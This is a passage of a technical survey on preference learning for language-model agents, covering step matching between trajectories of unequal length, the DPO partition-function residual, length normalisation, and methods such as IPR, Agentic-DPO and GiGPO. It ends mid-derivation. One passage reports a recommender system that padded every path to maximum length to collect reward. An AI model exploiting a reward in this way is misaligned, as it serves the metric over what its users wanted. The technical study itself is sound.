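# Matching steps between agent trajectories of different length in preference learning

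## Agent trajectories, preference pairs and the training loss

Preference learning trains an AI model from comparisons rather than from correct answers to copy. A developer collects pairs of outputs, marks the better one in each pair, and adjusts the model so that the better output becomes more likely relative to the other. For a chatbot, the two outputs are replies to the same message. Developers also use the method on agents, which are language models that carry out a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result, for example in a web shop or a simulated kitchen. An agent's output is a whole run of the task, and two runs of the same task often differ in length. To compare them step by step, a developer needs a step matching, a rule for which steps of one run correspond to which steps of the other. Different rules assign credit and blame to different actions, so the choice of rule can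 change what the agent learns.

### Trajectories

A trajectory is the record of one run. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, a study that trains agents on their own failed attempts, write it as an instruction followed by actions and observations in turn:

$$\tau = (u, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, o_{n-1}, a_n)$$

The instruction is $u$, the agent's actions are $a_1$ to $a_n$, and each $o_t$ is what the environment returns after an action, such as a web page or a line of text describing a room. A step, or turn, is one action together with the observation it responds to (the first action responds to the instruction). A step's history, $h_t$, is everything the agent has seen and done before that step. The agents in this study write some reasoning before each command, and Song and colleagues count that reasoning as part of the action.

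The agent's history is distinct from the environment's latent state, which the agent may see only in part. For example, a mug can be dirty even though no observation has shown it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines the agent's state as its history. This suits a language model, whose input is the text so far, but it means that two runs that diverge never return to the same state, even if the rooms and objects around the agent end up identical.

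Since the model chooses only the actions, Song and colleagues compute a trajectory's probability from the actions alone and mask out the text of the instruction and the observations. The probability is then a product with one factor per step:

$$\pi(\tau \mid u) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a preferred trajectory $\tau^+$ and a rejected trajectory $\tau^-$ for the same task. Trajectories are fairly easy to obtain. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists human experts, stronger language models, the agent's own exploration and groups of cooperating agents as sources. A person or an automated method then has to rank the trajectories.

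The simplest criterion for choosing the preferred run is task success. Song and colleagues let the agent attempt each training task, compare its final reward with that of an expert's run, and mark the run with the higher reward as preferred. They discard the pair if both runs complete the task.

A scorer can rank successful runs as well. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, sample several runs per question and give each the score

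$$S(\tau) = R(\tau) - 0.05\,\frac{U(\tau)}{U_{\max}} - 0.05\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $U$ counts tool calls, $T$ counts steps, and the maxima come from the same group of runs. The highest and lowest scorers become the pair. The two charges together never exceed 0.1, so a correct run always beats an incorrect one, and among correct runs economy decides.

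The ranking can also come from a user's wishes. For *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators carry out 151 smartphone tasks twice, once as a user who puts privacy first and once as a user who puts convenience first. Both runs count as feasible ways to do the task, so the rejected run need not contain a mistake. Which run is preferred depends on the user the agent is serving, so the ranking of the same two runs can reverse.

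Some datasets avoid the need to match steps between runs by collecting preferences over single decisions. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), the training data are outputs that people accepted or rejected in a particular decision context. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that stops an expert's run at each step, has the agent choose an action from that history, and lets it continue to the end. Methods like these need extra human judgements or an environment that can resume from a chosen point. When two runs have already been recorded, the trainer usually has only one label for the pair. Song and colleagues note that most current environments do not indicate when an agent took its bad action.

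### Why the two sides differ in length

Detours are the most visible cause of differences in length. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) shows two runs of the same task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Both were sampled from the same version of a model, but one succeeded in 14 turns and the other failed after 50. The model wrote 1,663 tokens (word fragments) in the successful run and 6,446 in the failed one. Failing agents in ALFWorld commonly wander until they reach the 50-turn limit.

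Failure can also make a run short. An agent in a web shop may buy the wrong item on its third turn, which ends the episode. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Zhang and colleagues found that successes and failures were closer in length and that failures could be shorter than successes. A run can also be short because the agent skipped something the task required.

In Lin and colleagues' privacy data, the preferred trajectory often has additional steps, such as refusing a permission, logging out, or clearing traces after the task. A trainer therefore cannot treat extra steps as a sign of bad work, because they may be either wasted or what the user wanted.

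### From a label to a loss

To turn labels into training, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice. It gives each trajectory a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of preferring one over the other depend only on the difference:

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \frac{e^{r(\tau^+)}}{e^{r(\tau^+)} + e^{r(\tau^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

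Equal rewards give even odds; a lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%.

Older methods fit a separate reward model to the labels and then run reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for single replies, skips the reward model. Its starting point is the usual training goal: earn high reward without drifting far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. A number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best policy for that goal has a known formula, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy:

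$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u)$$

The partition function $Z(u)$ is a normalising term that would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and so drops out when two outputs share one. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry model leaves the DPO loss for a pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+ \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+ \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^- \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^- \mid u)} \right)$$

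The loss falls as the probability of the preferred output, measured relative to the reference model, rises compared with that of the rejected output. This can happen without the preferred output becoming more likely in absolute terms. According to the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, the difference in practice typically grows because the rejected output becomes less likely. Misplaced blame is therefore a serious problem for agents, since much of the training lowers the probability of actions in rejected runs, including sensible ones.

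### The loss as a sum over steps

A trajectory's probability is a product over steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of one step:

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}, \qquad \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid u)} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t$$

If training raises the probability of an action from 0.2 to 0.3, its log-ratio goes from 0 to about 0.41. The environment's own probabilities, where an analysis includes them, appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel. For a preferred run of $N$ steps and a rejected run of $M$, the loss becomes

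$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell_t^+ - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{M} \ell_t^- \right)$$

Nothing in this formula requires $N$ and $M$ to be equal, and nothing in it pairs one step with another. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same form for single tokens, with separate lengths for the two sides. Xiong and colleagues derive it for agents that use tools and add a condition: the history and the action must fully determine the next observation, as they generally do when the tool is a code interpreter. If the environment involves chance, an extra term for good and bad luck remains and the loss is biased. (Unequal lengths cause trouble of their own in the derivation of Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, who normalise each side by its length.)

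The gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, shows how the single label reaches the steps:

$$\nabla L = -\beta\, w \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+) - \sum_{t=1}^{M} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid h_t^-) \right]$$

The weight $w$ is one number for the whole pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical, and shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Song and colleagues used on WebShop, every preferred action starts with a coefficient of +0.05 and every rejected action with −0.05, whether the action is decisive or routine.

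This uniformity is the main reason for comparing the runs separately at each step. Truong and colleagues object that the whole-run loss gives every action the same supervision, whatever it contributed, so they match the steps of the two runs by similarity and compare each matched pair. Lin and colleagues are concerned about dilution, because their trajectories average about 27 steps, of which only a few express the user's attitude to privacy.

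Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that DPO already does some credit assignment without step matching, although it is trained only on whole-output labels. One possible explanation is that when an action appears equally often in preferred and rejected runs, in similar circumstances, training on many pairs raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. Turn-by-turn comparisons can also miss an action's value, which may lie in what it makes possible later. For this reason, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) treats turn-by-turn feedback as a naive extension of chatbot training and uses preferences between full trajectories. Step matching is therefore most attractive when pairs are few, runs are long and the important steps are rare.

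### A mug on a shelf

For example, an agent has to put a clean mug on the shelf, but the mug on the table is dirty. This is a simpler version of the cleaning tasks in ALFWorld.

| Position | Preferred run | Rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to table | go to table |
| 2 | take mug | take mug |
| 3 | wash mug | look around |
| 4 | go to shelf | look around |
| 5 | place mug | go to shelf |
| 6 | | place mug |

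The rejected run failed because the agent never washed the mug, and the record has no step that corresponds to this omission. The runs diverge at the first "look around", but that step was harmless because the agent could still have washed the mug next. The second "look around" was probably a waste, but it wasn't fatal either. At "go to shelf", the agent gave up on washing, at least for the moment. "Place mug" completed the failure by putting a dirty mug on the shelf, but the preferred run ends with the same action.

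The label doesn't show why the rejected run lost, because other circumstances would produce the same label. If the mug had been clean all along, both runs would succeed, and the scorer of Truong and colleagues would still prefer the five-step run, by about 0.917 to 0.900 if every step counts as a tool call and these two runs form the whole group. In that case, the washing would be unnecessary and the rejected run would lose because of the looking around, even though the recorded actions and the label would be the same.

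The whole-run loss handles part of this without matching steps. If the observations and the agent's written reasoning also agree at positions 1 and 2, those steps have identical log-ratios in both runs and cancel. The loss then raises the probability of three actions (wash mug, go to shelf, place mug) and lowers the probability of four (look around twice, go to shelf, place mug). "Go to shelf" becomes more likely after washing and less likely after looking around, which is reasonable if the model distinguishes the two histories. If it doesn't, the two updates interfere, and the agent may learn little except noise from that action.

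The available rules treat these remaining steps differently. Comparing whole trajectories keeps the two sums and matches no individual steps. Padding adds artificial "no action" steps to the shorter run until the lengths agree, then compares the runs position by position. Gap-penalised matching keeps the steps in order and may leave some unmatched, with a penalty for each. Its simplest relative, the longest common subsequence, pairs only identical actions. Dynamic time warping also keeps the order, but it matches every step and lets one step match several. Optimal transport gives each step a weight and divides that weight among steps of the other run according to a transport plan, which in its basic form ignores order. Comparing actions only at shared points uses just the places where both runs have the same history. In the mug example, the only informative comparison this leaves is between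 "wash mug" and the first "look around".

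## When two steps can be compared: the same-history condition

Two steps from different runs are directly comparable when the agent chose both actions at the same history, meaning everything it had seen and done so far. The comparison then concerns a single decision, where one action was better than the other. In the mug example, after the two shared opening steps, only "wash mug" and the first "look around" meet this condition.

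The same-history condition is strict. If the agent's state is its full history, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) also assumes, histories that differ by even one line are different states, and DPO's derivation depends on the distinction between states.

### Why the partition function cancels

The argument for whole replies carries over to single steps. Let $q(h,a)$ be the total reward, net of the price of drifting from the reference model, that follows if the agent takes action $a$ at history $h$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best policy is then

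$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{q(h,a)/\beta}}{Z(h)}, \qquad Z(h) = \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{q(h,a)/\beta}$$

Besides normalising the probabilities, $Z(h)$ measures how promising the history is, since it is large when the reference model tends to choose actions that lead to high reward. Taking logarithms gives

$$q(h,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)} + V(h), \qquad V(h) = \beta \log Z(h)$$

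An action's log-ratio therefore measures how good the action is relative to the position the agent was already in, and $V(h)$ is the value of that position. Now suppose a label ranks action $a^+$ at history $h^+$ above action $a^-$ at history $h^-$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that label is

$$P = \sigma\left( \beta \ell^+ - \beta \ell^- + \beta \log \frac{Z(h^+)}{Z(h^-)} \right)$$

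If the histories are the same, the last term is the logarithm of 1, which is zero, and the ordinary DPO loss for a single action remains. If they differ, this residual partition term stays, and a trainer can't calculate it directly because it requires the true rewards and a sum over every action the model could write. Applying the standard DPO formula to matched steps leaves the term out.

Whole-run DPO escapes the problem even though most of its steps have different histories. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that, for the best policy, each log-ratio satisfies

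$$\beta \ell_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step. (For agents, this again requires an environment without chance.) In a sum over the whole run, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the starting history survives, and both runs share it. The same cancellation works for the remainders of two runs after any shared history, whatever their lengths. It fails when a rule breaks the sum into separately compared pairs or gives the steps unequal weights. (Shi and colleagues change the training goal so that the partition function no longer depends on the history, which leaves unequal length as the obstacle; *SDPO* (2025), a method for dialogue agents, takes equally long segments from both sides.)

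### The same action in two situations

The last step of the mug example shows what the residual term contains. Suppose that placing the mug ends the run, with a reward of 1 for a clean mug and 0 for a dirty one. Suppose also that the reference model, standing at the shelf, would go on to complete the task 90% of the time with a clean mug and 10% of the time with a dirty one, because it occasionally goes back to wash it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are:

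| | Clean mug | Dirty mug |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the history, $V(h)$ | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Value of "place mug", $q(h,a)$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Credit for "place mug", $q(h,a) - V(h)$ | +0.01 | −0.77 |

The history with the dirty mug still has a value of 0.77 because the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is small at this $\beta$, and the best policy would learn to go back to the sink. "Place mug" should become slightly more likely when the mug is clean and much less likely when it is dirty, but a rule that uses only the action's text can't distinguish the two cases.

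The residual term is the difference between the two history values, 0.22. If a trainer leaves it out, the model has to fit the label through its action probabilities alone. The gap between the two log-ratios is then about 2.2 too wide, which is a ninefold error in how likely one action becomes relative to the other.

Training still pushes in the right direction here, since the loss favours placing the clean mug over placing the dirty one. But suppose the agent in the rejected run had noticed the dirt at the shelf, gone back, and washed the mug on its last permitted turn. Although washing was the best action at that point, a rule that matches it with "wash mug" in the preferred run would still make it less likely, because it belongs to the rejected run. The two steps differ only in the agent's situation before it acted, and the residual term would have accounted for that difference.

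In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) study the same error in models trained on images. They examine pairs in which an answer is right for one image and wrong for an altered version of it, much as "place mug" is right for one mug and wrong for the other. They argue that the missing term shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily from one training example to the next. They solve this by putting both images into one prompt, so that the two sides share a context again.

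It is less clear how much damage the omission does. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the residual term doesn't depend on the model being trained. Leaving it out therefore changes the weight of each pair's gradient but not its direction. For the two "place mug" steps, the initial weight would be 0.50 instead of about 0.45. This would make little difference to a single update, but the error varies from pair to pair and persists throughout training.

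A trainer could instead try to estimate the term. According to *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), a method that lacks pairs with a common prompt has to learn the term explicitly, which means fitting a value function alongside the agent. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a simpler method, which compares replies to different prompts and gives less weight to pairs whose prompts are less similar. It assumes that similar prompts have similar partition functions. That assumption looks doubtful for agents, because two long histories can match in nearly every word but differ on whether the agent washed the mug, and two very different histories can leave the agent equally well placed to succeed.

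### Branching from an expert's run

If the environment can return to an earlier point, a trainer can create same-history comparisons instead of matching steps. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called IPR. As in the branching procedure mentioned earlier, the agent takes over a successful expert run at each step and finishes the task itself.

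The method then checks whether the agent's action was worse than the expert's. A frozen copy of the agent completes the task five times after each of the two actions, and each action's score is the average final reward. A pair enters the training data only if the agent's action scores below the expert's by more than a set margin (0.5 in ALFWorld, 0.01 in WebShop) and the agent's own run ends with a lower reward than the expert's.

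The loss compares everything from the branching point onwards. In the mug example, a branch after "take mug" could compare three expert steps (wash mug, go to shelf, place mug) with four agent steps (look around twice, go to shelf, place mug). The unequal lengths don't affect the cancellation, but every step in the losing remainder is penalized equally. Whole-run DPO would treat this pair identically, because the two shared opening steps cancel. IPR adds many more branching points, and some evidence that the action at each one was a mistake.

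With Llama-2-7B, a small open model, IPR averaged 69.4 points across WebShop, ALFWorld and a database-query environment in its best round of training, against 66.4 for the best round of Song and colleagues' whole-run training. Removing the step-level loss lowered IPR's WebShop score from 71.3 to 66.4, while removing the whole-run loss lowered it only to 70.2. The repeated completions also seem to be a fair guide to an action's quality, since their rankings of pairs of WebShop actions matched those of a hand-written scoring rule up to 82% of the time. IPR took 5.3 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for the whole-run method.

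IPR's advantage over whole-run training almost disappeared in later tests on newer models. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, IPR averaged 63.82 and whole-run training 63.47 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the gap was even smaller with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper explains that five completions per step give a noisy score, and that some behaviour is only useful over several actions. For example, the value of opening a fridge can't be judged from that action alone.

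This work's method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), therefore adds a unit between the step and the run, the sub-task. A language model divides the expert's run into sub-tasks. The agent starts from the history at the beginning of each one and produces its own sequence with the same number of steps. HPL estimates the value of each sequence from five completions that start where the sequence ends. It also keeps the whole-run comparison and IPR's comparison of remainders. HPL averaged 67.28 with the larger model, and removing the sub-task loss hurt performance more than removing either of the other two losses. Some of the gain comes from training on short, clear-cut comparisons first. In a separate test, dropping that schedule lowered the average from 67.81 to 65.30.

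HPL uses sequences of equal length to make the comparison fair. The partition function requires only that the sequences share a starting history. Requiring equal length can cut off an agent that needs four steps for something the expert did in three.

### One action, never carried out

IPR and HPL both need an environment that can resume from any chosen step, and both need many extra runs for scoring. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids both requirements by never carrying out the alternative action. At each step of an expert's run, it samples four possible next actions from the agent and discards any that are malformed or equivalent to the expert's action, such as a call to the same tool with the same arguments. Of the rest, the action to which the agent assigns the highest probability becomes the rejected one, and the expert's action is the preferred one. Each pair consists of two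 single actions, so there are no remainders of unequal length.

Agentic-DPO's results are strong for a method that takes so little compute. In the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with it succeeded 41.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% after imitating the expert. Whole-run preference training reached 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each run against other runs of the same task, reached 40.0%, but each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as a step of imitation, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO.

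Part of Agentic-DPO's improvement comes from its training data rather than from comparing actions. Chen and Yuille rewrite the data in several formats so that the model doesn't learn to prefer a particular style of tool call. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, imitation with these rewrites raised a 2-billion-parameter model from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the full method reached 90.9%. On the retail tasks, imitation with the rewrites gave the larger model only 23.8%, so most of the improvement there probably came from the comparisons.

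The method's weakness is that it never checks whether the rejected action was wrong. In the mug example, the harmless first "look around" would count as a mistake. If the kitchen had two sinks, so would walking to the one the expert didn't use. Rejecting the agent's most probable alternative targets an action it is likely to take, but as the agent improves, that alternative is more likely to be sound. The benchmark results suggest that such cases are rare or do little harm for small models that still make many real errors.

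Like the other methods that follow an expert, Agentic-DPO gives the agent no practice at recovering from positions it reaches only through its own mistakes, because all its comparisons lie on the expert's path. For example, an expert who always washes the mug before going to the shelf never shows the agent what to do there with a dirty mug.

### Finding shared points in existing runs

A trainer with several runs of the same task can look for points the runs have in common. *SEAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for software engineering agents. It merges the identical opening steps of many recorded runs into a tree and scores each branch by the share of its runs that succeeded. When the scores of two branches from the same point differ by more than 0.5, the higher-scoring branch becomes the preferred side of a training pair.

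This meets the same-history condition without new branching, but the scores are unreliable when they are based on few runs. If the two mug runs were the whole dataset, the branch starting with "wash mug" would score 1 and the branch starting with "look around" would score 0. The tree would then place the failure at a harmless step.

A looser approach groups steps by what the agent faces at the moment and ignores how it got there. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use it in GiGPO, a reinforcement-learning method that works with groups of eight runs instead of preference pairs. Whenever the same environment state occurs more than once in a group, GiGPO compares the actions taken there:

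$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R)}{F}$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward that followed the action, discounted for delay, so it is higher for actions closer to success. The mean is taken over all visits to that state, and $F$ is either their standard deviation or 1. GiGPO adds this score to an ordinary whole-run score. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $F = 1$, GiGPO succeeded on 86.1% of tasks in ALFWorld and 67.4% in WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. The grouping needs no extra runs and added about half a second to training rounds of about six minutes.

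However, an agent can reach the same state through different histories. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) describes an ALFWorld run in which the agent came to the same countertop twice, empty-handed both times. By one of those visits, it had already found and moved an object the task required. Grouping by state treats the two visits as the same decision, so an action can look good only because most of the work was already done when the agent took it.

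The agent's short memory makes this worse. In their experiments, which follow GiGPO's setup, the smaller Qwen2.5 models saw only the two most recent steps. In the mug example, "wash mug" would still be visible at the shelf. If the shelf were one move further away, that step would no longer be visible, and an agent with a clean mug and an agent with a dirty one could receive the same input. The partition function would cancel because the inputs are the same, but the comparison would still mix two different tasks.

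*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the distortion by comparing scores with those from groups of steps that share both the current state and the remembered history. Scores from GiGPO's state groups deviated noticeably from this standard, and whole-run scores deviated much more. Training only on the strict groups wasn't practical because they were scarce and small. The paper's method instead averages over groups with different amounts of shared history and gives the stricter ones more weight.

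The number of shared points depends on the environment and on how strictly the trainer defines them. In ALFWorld, where agents revisit the same few rooms and cupboards, *GAGPO* (2026) reports that only 7.0% of GiGPO's steps had no partner at one checkpoint and 4.7% at a later one. When the preceding steps must also agree, *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 44.5% of ALFWorld steps and 33.7% of WebShop steps received no signal, either because they had no partner or because all partners ended with the same result.

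Agents that search for information rarely see the same text twice. *KnowGPO* (2026) found that 48.2% of such an agent's steps had no matching step, even when retrieved texts with a similarity of at least 0.9 counted as the same. Irrelevant changes to a page can also hide a match. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) describes a test that inserted an advertisement into WebShop pages with 60% probability. The agent succeeded 75.3% of the time with exact text matching and 77.4% with approximate matching, so the loss from the advertisements was modest and mostly avoidable.

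Zhang, Shi and colleagues add recorded task progress to the state before they compare actions. This improved on a strong baseline by about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points with the Qwen2.5 models, and by 4 to 5 points in WebShop with newer models. The smallest gain, 0.47 points, is well within the variation between training runs. Their progress measure relies on task-specific rules and, in WebShop, on information from the program that scores purchases, and few real applications have either.

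### When only recorded pairs are available

Many preference datasets rule out all of these methods. An agent on a live website can't return to the moment before it bought something or sent a message. The people who recorded the runs may no longer be available to continue them from another point. Even with a simulator, branching with completions needs an automatic score for the result. Lin and colleagues' phone data has no obvious score, because the preference is about privacy, not success.

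With one preferred run, one rejected run and a single label, a trainer has very few steps where both runs share the same history. If reasoning counts as part of the action, as it does for Song and colleagues, two agents that both go to the table but explain it in different words no longer share a history after the first step. Ignoring the reasoning extends the shared history, but only until the first different command or observation.

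The trainer can still compare the whole runs, which is sound but gives every step the same initial weight. Comparing only the actions at the point of divergence is also sound if the label reflects that choice, but in the mug example it probably doesn't. The trainer can give separate credit to later steps, such as the decision to carry a dirty mug to the shelf, only by matching steps with different histories. This introduces the residual term, whose size is the difference between the values of the two histories. Matching is therefore safest when both agents had similar prospects, for instance when each was holding a clean mug and one had taken longer to find the sink.

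## Comparing whole trajectories: sums, averages and length

A trainer with only two recorded runs and one label can avoid the residual partition term by comparing whole runs instead of matching their steps. The trainer still has to combine each run's step scores into one number. According to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, the usual choices are the sum and the mean. The two give the same ranking when the runs are equally long, but they can disagree when the lengths differ.

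### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose a trainer adds a constant $c$ to the reward of every step. The difference between the two totals becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} (r_t^+ + c) - \sum_{t=1}^{M} (r_t^- + c) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t^+ - \sum_{t=1}^{M} r_t^- + c\,(N - M)$$

If the runs are equally long, the constant $c$ cancels. Otherwise, the longer run gains $c$ for each extra step. In the mug example, if every step earns 0.2, the preferred run totals 1.0 and the rejected run 1.2. The preferred run scores lower only because it is shorter. At −0.2 per step, it would score higher by the same amount.

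Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between equally long runs, so these comparisons can't reveal the constant. But it still affects behaviour when the agent can choose how long to continue. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model of preferences based on total reward may fail to recover the true rewards when runs of different lengths are possible from the same state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that an arbitrary constant can even determine whether ending the task looks desirable. It addresses this by treating a finished run as continuing forever in a state that earns zero reward.

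*ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in a recommender system that leads a user towards a target item through up to ten intermediate items. Each added item raised the expected reward, so within a few hundred training steps the system was producing nearly identical paths of maximum length for every user. Subtracting the average step reward from each step's reward removed the incentive to add items and improved the recommendations. The system was trained with reinforcement learning, but the same arithmetic applies to preference training.

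DPO is less exposed to this problem because its step scores have a natural zero. Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge runs by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. In their experiments, regret predicted people's preferences better than total reward did. An optimal step has no regret, so adding optimal steps to a run doesn't change its total regret. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best policy's log-ratios measure regret with the sign reversed.

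But a model in training has not reached that ideal. Suppose that training lowers the log-ratio of every recorded step by 0.5, in good and bad runs alike. For the ALFWorld pair described earlier, with a success in 14 turns and a failure after 50, the sums fall by 7 and 25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model now assigns the label 86% probability, though it has learned nothing about the task. The pair's gradient weight has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.14, so the pair will have little further effect on training.

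### Averaging by length

The simplest correction is to divide each sum by its number of steps:

$$\frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell_t^+ - \frac{\beta}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \ell_t^-$$

A constant now cancels whatever the lengths. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, uses this form with tokens in place of steps, because a summed margin partly reflects length rather than quality. Its $\beta$ is 5, far above the 0.1 in the earlier examples, which compensates for averages being much smaller than sums. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward method for agents that operate computers, averages step scores so that a longer run earns nothing extra. (In group-based reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues describe a related imbalance, where longer runs gain influence by supplying more training examples.)

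Averaging doesn't penalise some needless steps. If a run's steps average 0.2, a needless step that also scores 0.2 leaves the average unchanged, and one that scores 0.3 raises it. An agent could therefore look around the kitchen indefinitely without lowering its average. Averaging also dilutes mistakes, since one bad step counts for a sixth of a six-step run but only a fiftieth of a fifty-step run. Sums have a similar weakness, and *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) warns that occasional high rewards can mask dangerous behaviour in a total. Under either rule, a trainer who cares about one unacceptable action needs a separate penalty for it.

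Averaging does not guarantee that length stops mattering. One of the rewards that Hou and colleagues tested was the mean probability that the user accepts an item. Paths still grew to the maximum length, because this mean tended to rise as a path got longer.

There is also a theoretical cost, because the value of the starting history no longer cancels. If $G^+$ and $G^-$ are the total rewards of the two runs, the averaged margin for the best policy is

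$$\frac{G^+}{N} - \frac{G^-}{M} - V(h_1)\left(\frac{1}{N} - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

The last term is zero only when the lengths are equal. In the mug example, with a starting value of 0.9, it is 0.03, compared with 0.20 for the successful run's average reward. The shared opening steps no longer cancel either. Training raises the probability of "go to table" with a weight of one fifth and lowers it with a weight of one sixth, so the action becomes slightly more likely even though both agents took it. If the rejected run were shorter, these correct opening steps would become less likely.

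Results for single replies are mixed. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding length normalisation significantly hurt performance on two chatbot tests, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. According to the paper, this happens because the normalised loss maximises the average reward per token at the expense of the total.

### When length is part of the preference

Whether to remove the effect of length depends on why one run was preferred. If the label records success, the extra turns an ALFWorld agent spends wandering are a symptom of failure, and a model that learns only to be brief has not learned to complete the task. If the user also cares about speed or cost, the extra turns are part of the reason for the preference, and averaging discards that information.

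A trainer can make a preference for speed explicit. *SCOPE* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for agents, gives successful runs a bonus that is larger for shorter runs. Failed runs get no bonus, so the agent can't earn one by giving up early. The bonus depends on a run's length relative to the other successful runs, so doubling every length would not change it.

Caution often makes a good run longer. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains assistants to ask for missing details before calling a tool. In the pairs for this skill, the preferred conversations average 4.11 turns and the rejected ones 2.80, because the rejected assistant calls the tool with invented details. The same dataset includes pairs for declining requests that no tool can satisfy, where the preferred conversations take one turn and the rejected ones average 2.33. Always favoring longer runs, or always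 favoring shorter ones, would damage one of the two skills.

A fixed length penalty can also overcorrect. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests one on single replies ranked by people, who sometimes judge the longer answer to be better. Ordinary DPO made an 8-billion-parameter model's answers 68 tokens longer than the reference model's, and a smaller model's 96 tokens longer. The penalty removed 77 to 89% of the increase but reversed the bias, so the models preferred the shorter response in the pairs where length was at issue. By contrast, *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains a planner to choose the right level of detail, so the planner has to learn how long a plan should be. DPO's own sensitivity to length interferes with this, so the method adds a term that imitates the preferred plan directly.

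### How DMPO derives its weights

Shi and colleagues change the training goal so that averaging follows from a derivation instead of being added afterwards. Their loss, DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimisation), replaces the usual limit on drifting from the reference model. Ordinary DPO compares the two models' action probabilities at each history. DMPO compares their occupancy measures, which record how much of its time an agent spends on each combination of history and action:

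$$d^{\pi}(h,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} P(h_t = h,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

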